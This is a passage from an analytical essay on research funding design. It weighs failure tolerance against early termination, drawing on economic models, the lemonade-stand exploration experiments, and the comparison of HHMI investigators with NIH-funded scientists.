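The same model contains the best argument against the policy. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project, which is very profitable but takes two years and is indistinguishable from a poor project after the first. Capable applicants can choose between this and a quick, moderately profitable project. If lenders assume that unfinished projects are poor, they refuse to continue them. Capable applicants therefore choose quick projects, and only poor projects remain unfinished after a year. As a result, lenders never get evidence that their assumption deters the best projects.

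This outcome can persist however many of the applicants are capable. Suppose 80% of them are, and the slow, very profitable projects return 4 for the 2 they cost. Financing everyone for two years would earn at least 1.2 per applicant, even if the poor projects returned nothing, while financing only the quick projects earns 0.24. If only one applicant in ten were capable and the poor projects returned nothing, financing everyone for two years would pay only if the slow projects returned more than about 20. A funder looking for breakthroughs might consider that plausible, but one looking for ordinary good work would not.

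### How tolerance changes the choice of projects

Manso asked how failure tolerance affects a researcher who already has a funder. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, ask which projects a funder will accept if it knows it won't be able to stop them. They point out that funders often can't adjust their tolerance project by project, because a reputation for loyalty, or a bureaucracy that has trouble closing projects, affects the whole portfolio.

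In their model, a project needs money in two stages, and the first stage reveals something about its prospects. A committed funder pays for the second stage whatever happens, because stopping would damage its reputation too much. An uncommitted funder pays only if the first stage goes well. The researcher dislikes early termination, so she will accept worse terms from a committed funder. Whether she can offer enough to persuade a committed funder to back her depends on how much it expects to lose by continuing after a bad first stage.

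The numbers in the table are invented and measured in project-years of funding. The first stage costs 1 and the second costs 4. The first stage goes well half the time. The researcher minds early termination as much as losing 1 project-year of funding. The last two columns give the expected gain that she and the funder can share, and the project can start only if that gain is zero or more.

| Project | Value after a good first stage | Value after a bad one | Gain with committed funder | Gain with uncommitted funder |
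|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6.5 | 3.7 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| All-or-nothing | 9.0 | 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

The committed funder's promise is worth 0.5 to the researcher in either project, because it spares her a loss of 1 half the time. Keeping the promise costs the funder an average of 0.15 for the steady project, which is half of the difference between 4 and 3.7, and 2.0 for the all-or-nothing project. Because the promise costs more than it is worth only in the all-or-nothing project, the committed funder turns that project down and accepts the steady one, so a policy meant to encourage bold research can exclude it.

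Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare two doctoral programmes. Chicago has a reputation for cutting much of its intake after the general exams, so it can admit unconventional students and see how they do. MIT graduates most of the students it admits, which should make it prefer conventionally strong ones. They offer no admissions data, so the comparison only illustrates how a tolerant institution could become cautious without anyone in it fearing failure.

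Their word "radical" can mislead, however, because the property they define precisely is how "experimental" a project is, meaning how much its expected value depends on the result of the first stage. They say that this is different from risk. A project with a 1% chance of being worth 550 is extremely risky, but if its first stage reveals nothing, its expected value is 5.5 however that stage turns out. Even an uncommitted funder would go on to the second stage, so a funder loses nothing by promising not to stop the project. The theory therefore predicts that committed funders will avoid only those bold projects that can fail visibly in the first year. A theoretical agenda that nobody can assess for five years may be the kind that funders lose least by protecting.

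The theory also doesn't fully apply to funders that don't need a profit. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that this freedom is how universities and government laboratories have managed to tolerate failure and still pursue radical work. A charity has the same freedom, but protecting projects leaves it less able to support other work. Protecting four all-or-nothing projects like the one above would take eight project-years on average, enough for eight new first stages.

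When investors compete for entrepreneurs and most entrepreneurs fear early failure, every investor may find it more profitable to be known as loyal. Nobody will then finance the projects that only an investor who has not committed to tolerating failure would take. Fewer terminations may also make each one more embarrassing, which strengthens entrepreneurs' preference for loyal investors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use this to explain what they see as a lack of radical start-ups in Europe and Japan, though they describe their evidence as anecdotal. *Innovation Policies* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017), the later version, retains the possibility that no capital remains for the most experimental projects.

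Funding in stages can discourage novelty too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2016) argue in *Financing Risk and Innovation* that investors turn to less innovative firms when they expect money to be scarce at a venture's next round. Innovative ventures benefit most from staged funding, but they also suffer most if the next round never comes. Giving a venture more money at the start would protect it but would weaken the investor's power to stop it. A research funder that plans to stop most projects early therefore needs to set aside enough money to continue the ones that pass.

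### Adding fear to the calculation

The review example assumed that one agenda in ten is sound under either policy, but fear of the review could lower that share. With the good review, which passes 80% of sound agendas and 20% of unsound ones, early stopping still yields more breakthroughs unless fear lowers the share of sound agendas from 10% to below about 4.8%.

That margin shrinks quickly as the review gets worse. If the review passes 60% of sound agendas, early stopping loses once the sound share falls below 6.3%. If it passes half of them, the threshold rises to 7.6%, and if it passes only 37%, there is no margin left. A funder with mediocre reviews therefore has to worry about fear far more than one with good reviews, although both may frighten applicants equally.

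Each of the other two theories strengthens the case for early stopping. If Dewatripont and Maskin are right, a credible review also deters researchers who know their agendas are poor. If that raised the share of sound agendas to 15%, the same review would yield about 3.3 breakthroughs instead of 2.35. If Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf are right, the patient funder may also pick less valuable agendas. If its breakthroughs were worth a quarter less on average, early stopping would be better as long as the share of sound agendas stayed above about 3.5%. Whether a review deters more researchers with good agendas than with bad ones depends on how much they know about their own prospects and how much they fear being stopped.

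The example leaves out the cost of starting new agendas, which need new staff and equipment. The funder that stops early starts 29 agendas instead of 12. But even if every start required an extra project-year, early stopping would still yield about 1.6 breakthroughs, compared with 1.0 for patience.

Partial results are harder to account for. An agenda that never reaches its goal may still produce a useful tool, a theorem or a convincing demonstration that an approach can't work. The patient funder pays for about 11 unsound agendas to run their full five years, so it should get more of these by-products per agenda than a funder that stops most of its agendas after one year. If by-products are worth much compared with breakthroughs, counting only breakthroughs unfairly favours early stopping.

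The biggest omission may be the supply of researchers. With the good review, the early-stopping funder dismisses about 22 of its 29 teams after a year. If those researchers leave the field, it loses what they learned and the better ideas some of them would have had on a second attempt. A small field may not even have 29 capable teams. The extra starts would then go to weaker applicants, and the share of sound projects would fall even if nobody fears the review.

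## Laboratory experiments on pay, termination and exploration

Laboratory experiments can measure how people respond to fear of a review by randomly assigning similar people to do the same task on different terms. Ederer and Manso used this method in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013) to test Manso's prediction that people explore more when early failure is not penalized and later success is rewarded. They report 379 participants, although the groups they describe add up to 363.

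### The lemonade stand

Each player ran a computer lemonade stand for 20 periods. Each period, they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon. They then saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback, such as a complaint that the lemonade was too sweet. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling green, sour, expensive lemonade in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location.

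The most profitable plan was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at the school. A player who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices just to match the previous manager's profit, so exploring tended to look like a mistake at first.

Some players received a fixed wage of 50 francs a period, with 100 francs worth one dollar. Others received 50% of the stand's profits from the whole game. A third group had what Ederer and Manso call an exploration contract, which paid nothing for the first ten periods and 50% of the profits from the last ten. Two more groups had the exploration contract, but the game would end after ten periods for any player who had earned less than 800 francs by then. In one of these groups, players would receive 250 francs in severance pay if the game ended early.

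| Pay scheme | Players | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Profit share | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration contract | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration contract with termination | 71 | 47% | 45% of those who played on |
| The same with severance pay | 78 | 59% | 65% of those who played on |

The exploration contract outperformed both the fixed wage and the profit share by a statistically significant margin. The fixed wage's lead over the profit share is less certain (p = 0.09). Players with the exploration contract also made the most profit for the stand, averaging 111 francs a period against 102 under the fixed wage and 96 under the profit share, although they were paid less than either of the other groups. Average profits in the first ten periods were similar under all three schemes, so the early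 exploration cost the employer little.

The fixed wage did not penalize failure at all, yet it produced fewer discoveries than the exploration contract, which may be partly because players searched less carefully. Ederer and Manso gave everyone a table for recording their choices and profits, and 82% of players with the exploration contract kept careful records in it, compared with 55% of those on the fixed wage. Fixed-wage players also spent less time on each decision, 24 seconds compared with 31. This difference in decision time appeared even in the first ten periods, when neither group's pay depended on results, so the prospect of a later reward seems to have made people search more carefully.

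The evidence that poor records led to missed discoveries is weaker. Among fixed-wage players, 65% of those who kept fuller records ended at the school, compared with 47% of the others. With only 51 players in the group, that gap could be due to chance. Fixed-wage players also tried other locations less often, which may partly explain why they missed the school. Either way, a funder that offers security but no incentive for eventual success should expect worse results than the exploration contract produced.

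### What the threat of stopping did

The threat of termination eliminated the contract's effect on exploration. Players who faced it chose locations outside the business district 47% of the time in the first ten periods, slightly less often than players with an ordinary profit share. In the questionnaire afterwards, players said the threat had forced them to concentrate on the business district.

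The payoffs make this understandable. *Fostering innovation* (Matthewes, Nassar and Zihlmann, 2022), which later reused the game's parameters, gives the highest possible profit per period as 100 francs in the business district and 200 at the school. Suppose a player makes a profit of 40 francs a period (an invented figure) while searching. She can search for three periods and still reach 800 by returning to the business district for the other seven. If she searches for longer, she has to find the best recipe at the school by the end of the seventh period or the game will end. Success would then pay her 1,000 francs over the last ten periods, compared with 500 for playing safe and nothing for failure. She should continue only if her chance of success is above one half, or above one third if she would receive 250 francs in severance pay. The players didn't know these payoffs, but they faced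 this kind of gamble.

The evidence that severance pay helps is weaker than it appears from the 45% and 65% figures, which leave out the players whose game ended early (13 without severance pay and 21 with it). If those players are counted as not having found the school, the shares fall to about 37% and 47%. Ederer and Manso also found no clear benefit from severance pay when they included everyone (p = 0.32). Severance pay did raise exploration in the first ten periods, from 47% to 59%, but the increase was only just statistically significant. The finding that the threat of termination is harmful remains whether or not the stopped players are included.

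By a rough calculation, stopping players early would have produced fewer discoveries than the exploration contract even if the experimenters had given the unused periods to new players. The budget for 71 full games would have covered about 78 starts and produced about 29 discoveries, compared with about 57 under the exploration contract. But this comparison is unfair to early stopping, because every player could have found the school, so there were no hopeless projects for a review to save money by ending.

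The result also depends on what the review rewarded. Ederer and Manso set the 800-franc threshold at a level players could reach without exploring. A funder that asks for respectable results after a year sets a similar test. A review that asks whether the researcher has tried the most doubtful part of the project, which Steinhardt advises doing first, might instead encourage exploration, but the experiment did not test this.

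### Risk aversion and a simpler game

Dislike of risk explains part of the caution. Ederer and Manso measured it after the game and divided the players at the median. The more risk-averse half explored less and were less likely to end at the school under the profit share, and also under the threat of termination. The two halves did not clearly differ under the fixed wage, the exploration contract or the contract with severance pay. This fits the idea that tolerance works partly as insurance, but risk aversion was not randomly assigned and may be correlated with other traits that affect how people play. Risk aversion also can't be the whole explanation, since the exploration contract beat the profit share even among the less risk-averse players. Some people on a profit share may have expected too little from the other locations.

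Players might also have taken their contract as a hint, since someone who earns nothing for the first ten periods might guess that the employer wants them to experiment. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more people both the profit-share and exploration contracts and had each person roll a die to decide which one applied. Of those who rolled the exploration contract, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those who rolled the profit share. The contract's effect therefore did not depend on players taking it as a hint.

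In the second experiment, 30 people in Los Angeles played a game in which they didn't have to guess the odds. They prospected for gold over two periods and could choose a known mountain, a new mountain or staying at home. The known mountain paid 100 gold nuggets half the time. The new one either always paid 100 or never paid, so one attempt showed which it was, but it took slightly more effort, which the experimenters charged as a small fee. Everyone played under all three contracts, which were a fixed wage, a 10% profit share, and an exploration contract that paid 10% of the gold from only the second period.

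| Chance that the new mountain pays | Tried it first, profit share | Tried it first, exploration contract | Stayed at home first, exploration contract | Employer's expected profit, profit share | Employer's expected profit, exploration contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 75.5 | 59.5 |
| 35% | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| 45% | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 94.2 | 103.1 |
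| 50%, unknown to players | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 96.0 | 103.3 |

At 35%, the exploration contract worked almost exactly as the theory predicts. Only 3 of the 30 players tried the new mountain first under the fixed wage, and 25 stayed at home. With a profit share alone, the employer would have had to offer 27% of the gold instead of 10% to make exploring worthwhile for a risk-neutral player. The employer's gain from the exploration contract was small and came mainly from paying less, because total output was about 97 nuggets under either contract. Players had only two periods, which left little time to use a discovery.

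The first row fits Holmström's warning that tolerance can let people slack off. When the new mountain had only a 5% chance of paying, more than half of the players under the exploration contract stayed at home in the first period, and the employer did much worse than under a profit-sharing contract.

### Later experiments

The later result hardest to reconcile with Ederer and Manso's findings comes from an experiment that was not designed to test the exploration contract. Matthewes and colleagues had 90 people, mostly students, play the lemonade game in Strasbourg in January 2020 and paid them all an ordinary profit share. *Nudging innovation*, the working-paper version, reports that about 80% of the 30 players in the control group ended at the school. In Ederer and Manso's experiment, 40% of the profit-share group ended there, compared with 80% of the group given the exploration contract.

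That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the players came from different countries and took part years apart, so its cause is unknown. If most people in some groups explore anyway, tolerating failure can add little in those groups. A direct replication is needed to find out how much the original result depends on who plays. Huang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered one with all five pay schemes in Shanghai and three of them in Massachusetts. Their registry entry, last updated in March 2026, listed the trial as under way and gave no results.

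Matthewes and colleagues tested the effect of progress reports that had no bearing on pay. After periods 3, 6, 9 and 12, one group reported its profits, another described its strategy and the reasons for it, and a third made no report. The researchers expected the strategy reports to encourage exploration by drawing attention away from profits, but average profit in the final period was 133 with strategy reports, 142 with profit reports and 146 with none. These differences could be due to chance. The researchers stopped at 90 players under a rule they had set in advance, which was too few to detect small effects. The experiment does not support the idea that people explore more when asked about their methods instead of their results.

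Other experiments have tested pay for creative work but not tolerance or termination. Sarrazin (2026), in *Incentives and Creativity in Groups*, asked 160 groups of three to invent two-word clues that would help a stranger guess a target word. Some groups competed for a bonus based on the number of clues they produced, others for one based on how useful or how original their clues were, and the rest got flat pay. Paying for quantity raised the number of clues and their average originality, and produced the most clues that were both useful and original. Paying for originality did not make clues more original. This agrees loosely with Ederer and Manso, since a bonus for quantity rewards bad ideas as well as good ones, so groups lose little when an attempt fails.

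Sarrazin also found that groups discarded their most original clues when they revised and chose among them, even when the bonus rewarded originality. Panels that pick winners at an early stage may do the same, but this is only indirect evidence, because the players were choosing word clues and Sarrazin measured originality by how far apart software placed the words in meaning.

Sarrazin reviews studies with mixed results. Laske and colleagues (2024) found that paying for any idea worked at least as well as paying more for good or original ones. Blaufus and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding either input or output increased the number of innovative ideas, but rewarding output led to less complex ones. In a field experiment at a large technology company, Gibbs and colleagues (2017) found that rewards brought better ideas from more employees, though not more ideas in total.

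Some experiments found that financial incentives had little effect or made performance worse. *How do Incentives Affect Creativity?* (2012) compared a flat fee, payment by results and a tournament in a word task and found very small effects. Individual skill mattered far more. Kleine, in *Incentives hurt creative breakthrough irrespective of the incentives’ frame*, found that financial incentives made people worse at the candle problem, a puzzle that requires a sudden insight about how to use everyday objects. These results count against the broad claim that well-designed pay can increase creativity. They are weaker evidence about when a funder should start judging results, because neither experiment compared early rewards with late ones.

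The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. In an experiment described in Quartz's *Can you pay people to be more creative?*, prizes raised creativity in closed tasks, which had set limits. Open tasks, such as describing a future society, had no such limits, and Sarrazin's review concludes that rewards work less well for tasks of this kind. The lemonade stand is a closed task with a best answer, so it favours any scheme that pays for success.

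### Why the game can't set the length of a grant

Ederer and Manso assigned contracts at random, so they can attribute the differences in their players' behaviour to the contracts, which studies of real funders can rarely do. The experiment shows that the threat of termination can make people choose safer work, even within an hour and with only a few dollars at stake. This supports the mechanism in Manso's theory, at least for the people who took part.

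Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment does not show whether a funder should wait two years or seven. They always placed the review or the start of performance pay after the tenth period, so they did not test whether five periods without either would have worked as well, or fifteen better. Even if they had, the result could not be converted into years, because nobody knows how many years of research correspond to one period of the game. Players also saw their exact profit and an accurate customer comment within moments of each choice, whereas a scientist may wait years for a result and then not know what it means.

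The experiment also did not test how contracts affect who applies. The experimenters assigned the contracts, so participants could not seek out a lenient one in order to coast or avoid a strict one out of fear. Ederer and Manso leave open how to attract creative people while keeping shirkers away. Real funders have to deal with that problem as well as with the behaviour of the people they have chosen.

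## Howard Hughes investigators compared with NIH-funded scientists

Researchers have to study real funders to learn how scientists respond to funding terms over many years, with their own careers at stake. Azoulay and colleagues, including Manso, compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists in a 2011 study. HHMI's terms are close to those Manso's theory recommends for exploration. But the scientists were not randomly assigned to funders, so the result depends on how well the two groups match.

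### The two sets of terms

The standard NIH project grant, the R01, runs for three to five years. Around 2012 it averaged $1.7 million, and about one application in five succeeded, according to *NIH Peer Review* by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso. A panel of scientists from related fields scores each application, and the NIH funds the best-scoring ones until its budget is spent. If a renewal application fails, the grant ends at once, though the scientist can revise it and reapply. Many life scientists also have contracts under which their departments owe them little once their grants and start-up money run out.

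NIH review panels put great weight on preliminary results, so applicants have often finished two of a proposal's three aims before they submit it, and they use the new grant to prepare their next application. Azoulay and colleagues accept that this may be harmless for established scientists with well-funded laboratories. Many of the NIH-funded scientists in the HHMI comparison were probably in that position, so the R01 terms may have constrained them less than they constrain most applicants.

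HHMI investigators stay at their own universities and typically lead groups of 10 to 25 people. They have five-year terms, a lenient first review and the freedom to change direction. If they fail a review, HHMI supports them for two more years while their laboratories wind down, so even the least successful investigators get about seven years of funding.

| Term | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment in the 1990s |
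|---|---|---|
| Length | Three to five years | Five years |
| First renewal review | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| After a failed renewal | Money stops at once | Two-year phase-down |
| What the money is for | A project with stated aims | The scientist's work in general |
| Feedback from reviewers | Some | Detailed, from eminent scientists |

HHMI therefore differs from the R01 programme in five of its rules, and it also gives its investigators more money.

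### How the study matched the scientists

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 early-career prize winners, all NIH-funded life scientists. They tracked both groups' publications through 2006. Because the groups differed at the start, the study used two statistical methods to account for the differences.

The first was propensity weighting, which starts by estimating, from each scientist's record, the chance that HHMI would have appointed them. In a made-up example, ten scientists each have a 20% chance and ten stronger ones each have a 50% chance, and HHMI appoints two from the first group and five from the second. A direct comparison would be unfair because most of the investigators come from the stronger group and most of the others from the weaker one.

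To correct this, the method weights each investigator by 1 divided by their chance of appointment, so the two weaker investigators count as five people each and the five stronger ones as two each. It weights each scientist HHMI passed over by 1 divided by their chance of being passed over, so the eight weaker ones count as 1.25 people each and the five stronger ones as two each. Each group then represents ten weaker and ten stronger scientists.

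The method fails for scientists who have no counterpart in the other group, such as a prize winner whom HHMI would never have considered. Azoulay and colleagues excluded these scientists, which reduced the sample from 466 to 417.

The second method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's output changed instead of how much each produced. Suppose the investigators went from 1.0 top papers a year before appointment to 1.8 afterwards, while the prize winners went from 0.5 to 0.6 over the same years (these numbers are also invented). The prize winners' output grew by 20%. If the investigators' output had grown at that rate, it would have reached 1.2, so 1.8 is 50% more than expected. This method removes any advantage the investigators had all along, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the selection committee chose scientists who were already about to improve, as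 a good committee tries to do.

### What changed after appointment

In Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates, which combine both methods, the investigators published 39% more papers after appointment than expected from the comparison group. They published 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations and 97% more in the top 1% (the paper's introduction gives 96%). They also published 35% more "flops", defined as papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age.

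The investigators published more papers of every kind, so the last column below shows each estimate divided by the growth in papers. These results are approximate because each estimate comes from a separate calculation.

| Kind of paper | Change in number | Change in share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | none |
| Top 5% | +55% | +12% |
| Top 1% | +97% | +42% |
| Flops | +35% | −3% |

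Most of the increase in top 5% papers came from publishing more papers. The increase in top 1% papers was larger than extra output alone would explain, as one would expect if the investigators were taking bigger risks.

The 35% rise in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems. Flops hardly changed as a share of all papers, so the figures don't show that any given paper was more likely to fail. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the flops count against the idea that HHMI simply picked rising stars. This argument has some merit, because scientists who were merely getting better should have had a smaller share of flops, and the investigators did not.

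The study also measured changes in the investigators' research topics, using the subject keywords that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to papers. After appointment, the investigators' papers had newer keywords than the comparison group's, and their keywords differed more from those on their earlier papers than the comparison group's did. This fits Manso's account of exploration, but it also fits a simpler one in which scientists who no longer have to follow a project plan move to whatever interests them, and those with more staff can cover more subjects.

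The investigators' NIH scores are more informative. Many HHMI investigators also apply for NIH grants, and after appointment their applications' scores worsened relative to the comparison group's. If HHMI had only identified people who were about to do better work by the usual standards, their scores should have improved. Panels that want preliminary results may have disliked the more exploratory proposals. But the investigators may also have put less effort into applications they no longer depended on, or panels may have been reluctant to give more money to rich laboratories, although the NIH asks reviewers to ignore budgets.

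The two groups' output of top papers began to diverge only four to five years after appointment. This delay makes it less likely that the difference came from HHMI's name alone attracting citations, or from outstanding results the investigators already had waiting to be published, since either would probably have caused a sudden jump. The delay is less useful for telling whether tolerance of failure or extra money caused the difference, because a laboratory that hires more people also needs several years to turn their work into papers.

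Because of the delay, funders can misjudge their own policies if they test them too early. If HHMI had compared its new investigators with similar scientists after three years, it would have found little benefit and might have concluded that its terms were a waste of money.

### Whether HHMI had picked the winners already

By the time of appointment, the investigators had published an average of 8.5 top 1% papers each, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting and difference-in-differences can adjust for this gap, but the adjustment has to be large, and both methods rely on what the researchers could measure. HHMI's reviewers could also judge the quality of a candidate's current ideas, and they may have recognized who was about to do very good work over the next decade.

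The estimates are sensitive to the adjustments. A plain difference-in-differences calculation puts the increase in top 1% papers at about 44%, less than half of the preferred figure. It isn't clear which is more accurate. The weighted version compares scientists with more similar records, but it can give a few unusual scientists a lot of influence, and because top 1% papers are rare, those few could change the result. If the increase was 44% and total output rose by about 39%, as in the preferred estimate, the higher output would explain nearly all of the increase in top 1% papers, and there would be little sign that the investigators' papers had become more likely to be breakthroughs.

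The size of the investigators' lead also depends on the comparison group. In 2009, MIT News reported from an early version of the study that the investigators had produced three times as many top 1% papers as the prize winners. That version also compared the investigators with 92 scientists who held MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects after a demanding selection. The investigators had produced 50% more top 1% papers than this group and about the same number of top 5% papers.

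A better comparison group would be scientists whom HHMI narrowly rejected. They would have impressed the same reviewers in the same year, so any promise that the reviewers could see but the data don't capture would be more evenly spread between the two groups. Azoulay and colleagues did not have such a group. Some of the prize winners may have applied to HHMI unsuccessfully, but the study does not separate them from those who never applied.

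Selection could also have made HHMI's effect look too small. Committees tend to choose scientists after an unusually good run, partly due to luck, and the scientists' results usually fall back towards their average afterwards. If HHMI appointed scientists at such a peak, they would have had to improve just to maintain their results. Nobody knows the size of this bias or of the bias from hidden promise, so the two probably don't cancel out. Still, this bias is a reason not to treat 44% or 97% as an upper limit.

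The timing of the later papers, their keywords and the harsher NIH scores make it hard to believe that selection explains the whole difference, but it could still explain half. A committee looking for original people would choose scientists who were already about to move into new subjects. Their work might well take five years to attract attention, and NIH panels might well give them harsher scores in the meantime.

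### How much the HHMI name was worth

HHMI investigators list the institute alongside their university on every paper, so some of their extra citations might come from readers who trust the name. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. If the effect is large, counting papers in the top 1% by citations exaggerates what HHMI's funding terms achieved.

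Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, tested this with papers that HHMI investigators had published before their appointment. HHMI's money and freedom could not have improved those papers, so any increase in citations after the appointment should come from the attention it brings. They matched papers by investigators appointed between 1984 and 2003 with papers by early-career prize winners. The papers in each pair appeared in the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors, and followed almost the same citation path until the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 papers, about half of the total.

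Appointment had a small effect on citations to earlier papers. The graphs of citation trends show no detectable boost for papers published two or more years before appointment. Only papers from the year just before it clearly gained, receiving about 24 more citations over the next ten years than the papers they were paired with, which averaged 68. That moved a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile of the sample.

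The boost was concentrated where readers had more reason to be unsure of a paper's quality. Papers in less prestigious journals gained about twice as much as those in leading ones, and papers on newer subjects gained more than those on established ones. Less eminent investigators benefited more than famous ones.

This test is reassuring about old papers, but the HHMI–NIH comparison counts papers written after appointment. Those papers are new when readers first see the HHMI name on them, and they are more likely to cover new subjects, so they resemble the papers that gained most. An increase of 24 on 68 is about 35%. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the number of citations needed for the top 1% would cut the number of papers that reach it to a quarter. If every paper by an investigator got 35% more citations because of the name, about 83% more of them would reach the top 1%. Prestige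 could then account for most of the preferred estimate.

The real effect may be smaller. A paper less than a year old has hardly any citation history, so the matching could not ensure that the two papers in a pair were equally good. The recent papers may even have persuaded HHMI to make the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues found that citations from members of the National Academy of Sciences and existing HHMI investigators, the groups that supply the selection panel, did not explain the increase. But other readers could have recognised the better papers for themselves.

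Second, *Matthew* compares papers written after appointment. Azoulay and colleagues paired investigators with prize winners who had the same number of earlier hits, the same gender and the same graduation year. The investigators' later papers collected about 10 more citations each, or 12%, and the advantage shrank by more than a third when the paired papers also came from the same journal. That 12% includes any effect HHMI might have had on an average paper, through better work as well as prestige. Under the same assumption about the top 1%, a 12% advantage would raise the number of top papers by about 25%, not 83%.

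Even this is only a rough upper limit on the effect of prestige. If the investigators took more risks, their average citations might have fallen, and the prestige of the HHMI name could have offset the loss. Prestige might also help novel papers more than average ones. Still, prestige alone probably can't explain a 42% increase in the share of papers that reach the top 1%, although it could explain a good part of it.

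The 12% figure, which covers 20 years of appointments instead of three, is also evidence about HHMI's terms. It suggests that the average paper by an HHMI investigator was not cited much more than the average paper by a prize winner with a similar record. An advantage that appears mainly in the number of papers and at the extreme top of the citation distribution would be easy to miss in such an average. A funder that wants reliably good papers therefore has less reason to copy HHMI than one that wants a few exceptional papers.

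### The extra money

HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the scientists in the comparison group but no more papers per dollar, which implies that they had at least about 39% more money. Some of the increase in top papers would therefore have happened under any rules that gave the same people more money.

If money had only bought more of the same kind of work, the number of top 1% papers should also have grown by about 39%. The preferred estimate is much higher, which suggests that something else changed. But money can also buy better equipment and attract better students, so it may improve papers as well as increase their number. In the early version of the study, according to MIT News, each investigator had trained an average of 1.13 scientists who later won early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 in the prize-winner group. That is an achievement, but it also gives some support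 to the idea that the investigators had exceptionally able people in their laboratories.

For a funder with a fixed budget, the relevant measure is top papers per dollar. On the preferred estimate, HHMI's approach produces more top papers per dollar if an investigator's total budget is less than 1.97 times that of a comparable NIH-funded scientist. On the plain estimate, the limit is 1.44 times. HHMI investigators had budgets at least 1.39 times as large, so the plain estimate leaves almost no advantage per dollar.

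This calculation may undervalue HHMI's approach. The investigators already ran successful laboratories, and a large laboratory usually gets less out of an extra dollar than a small one. If NIH-funded scientists had received the same increase without the freedom, their output per dollar might have fallen. A comparison with equally well-funded laboratories on ordinary project grants would settle the question, but the study did not include one.

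Longer NIH grants would also leave more scientists without funding. Azoulay and colleagues report that the NIH had about 27,000 R01 grants running around 2012 and approved 4,000 new projects a year. If it made every grant last twice as long without a larger budget, it could start only half as many. The average time between finishing a doctorate and winning a first R01 had already risen from 7.25 years in 1965 to 12.8 in 2005. HHMI can offer long appointments without making this wait much longer because it supports so few people, and many of those it turns down can still apply to the NIH.

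### Which term did the work

Even if selection, prestige and money explained none of the difference, it would be unclear which of HHMI's five terms mattered, because all 73 investigators had all five. The lenient first review is particularly important in Manso's theory, but the investigators might have done just as well with a strict review and complete freedom to change projects. The two-year phase-down might have been enough to calm their fears without any leniency. Detailed feedback could have helped them drop bad ideas sooner, although people who praise tolerance usually have the opposite in mind.

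NIH project grants commit scientists to aims that a panel has approved, and the investigators' proposals came to score worse with these panels. This is weak evidence that freedom to choose the work mattered, since a longer grant for an approved project would not have funded proposals that panels disliked. It remains a guess, because the investigators might have stayed with safer subjects if HHMI had given them the same freedom for only two years.

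The study's elite sample also limits how widely its findings apply. HHMI's selection committee consists almost entirely of members of the National Academy of Sciences, and it chooses people who have already shown for years that they work hard and have good ideas. Tolerating failure carries little risk with such people because few of them are likely to coast. In Manso's model, job security has the drawback that it can encourage idleness, and HHMI addresses this by choosing carefully before it makes any promises. A funder that gave the same terms to less proven researchers could get a different result, and the study doesn't show how different.

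Less established scientists might also gain more. They have fewer other grants to fall back on, so a strict early review should worry them more than someone with a famous laboratory. The data can't separate these two possibilities, because even the comparison group consisted of prize winners.

Azoulay called the study "the first word on the topic, not the last." He told MIT News that a division of labour between funders might be best, and that the study's conclusion was not that the NIH should turn itself into HHMI.

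### HHMI's own reviews

HHMI's support depends on passing periodic reviews. In the group that Azoulay and colleagues studied, 15.5% of the investigators who came up for a first review did not get a renewal, and 28.3% of those who came up for a second review failed it. These percentages match 11 of 71 people at the first review and 17 of the remaining 60 at the second, which would mean that about four in ten investigators lost their appointments within two reviews, or roughly ten years.

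An investigator's publication record since appointment predicted whether HHMI would renew them at the second review, but not at the first. Only about 11 investigators failed the first review, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship there. If early results did count for little, the first review gave investigators no reason to choose safe projects, because a string of quick, respectable papers would not have reduced their roughly one in six chance of losing the appointment.

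By the second review, in contrast, investigators had had about ten years to produce something, and those who hadn't were more likely to lose their appointments. This is closer to the exploration contract in the lemonade-stand experiment than to the fixed wage. The investigators' lead in top papers emerged around the first review and grew as the second approached, so the prospect of a demanding review may have contributed to their success, although papers published in those years came from work they had begun earlier.

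The study compares early, strict review with review that is lenient at first and selective later. People who cite HHMI as proof that funders should not judge researchers have misunderstood its terms. The study has no group of scientists with permanent funding, so it offers no evidence that a funder should never stop funding anyone. It also doesn't support stopping most projects after a year, since the HHMI investigators' advantage would not yet have been visible.

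By its 2024 competition, HHMI had moved its first review even later by appointing investigators for seven years at a time instead of five. The scientists appointed in the 1990s can't show whether the two extra years help, because none of them had a seven-year term.

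## Other comparisons of long and short research funding

HHMI gave its investigators several unusual terms at once, so finding out which mattered requires comparisons in which fewer things vary. Ordinary grants rarely provide such comparisons, because longer grants are usually larger too. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) examined about 222,000 grants of up to ten years and $2 million that large American research universities received from 2000 to 2012. Grants longer than six years were extremely rare, and each extra year came with about $500,000 more in total funding.

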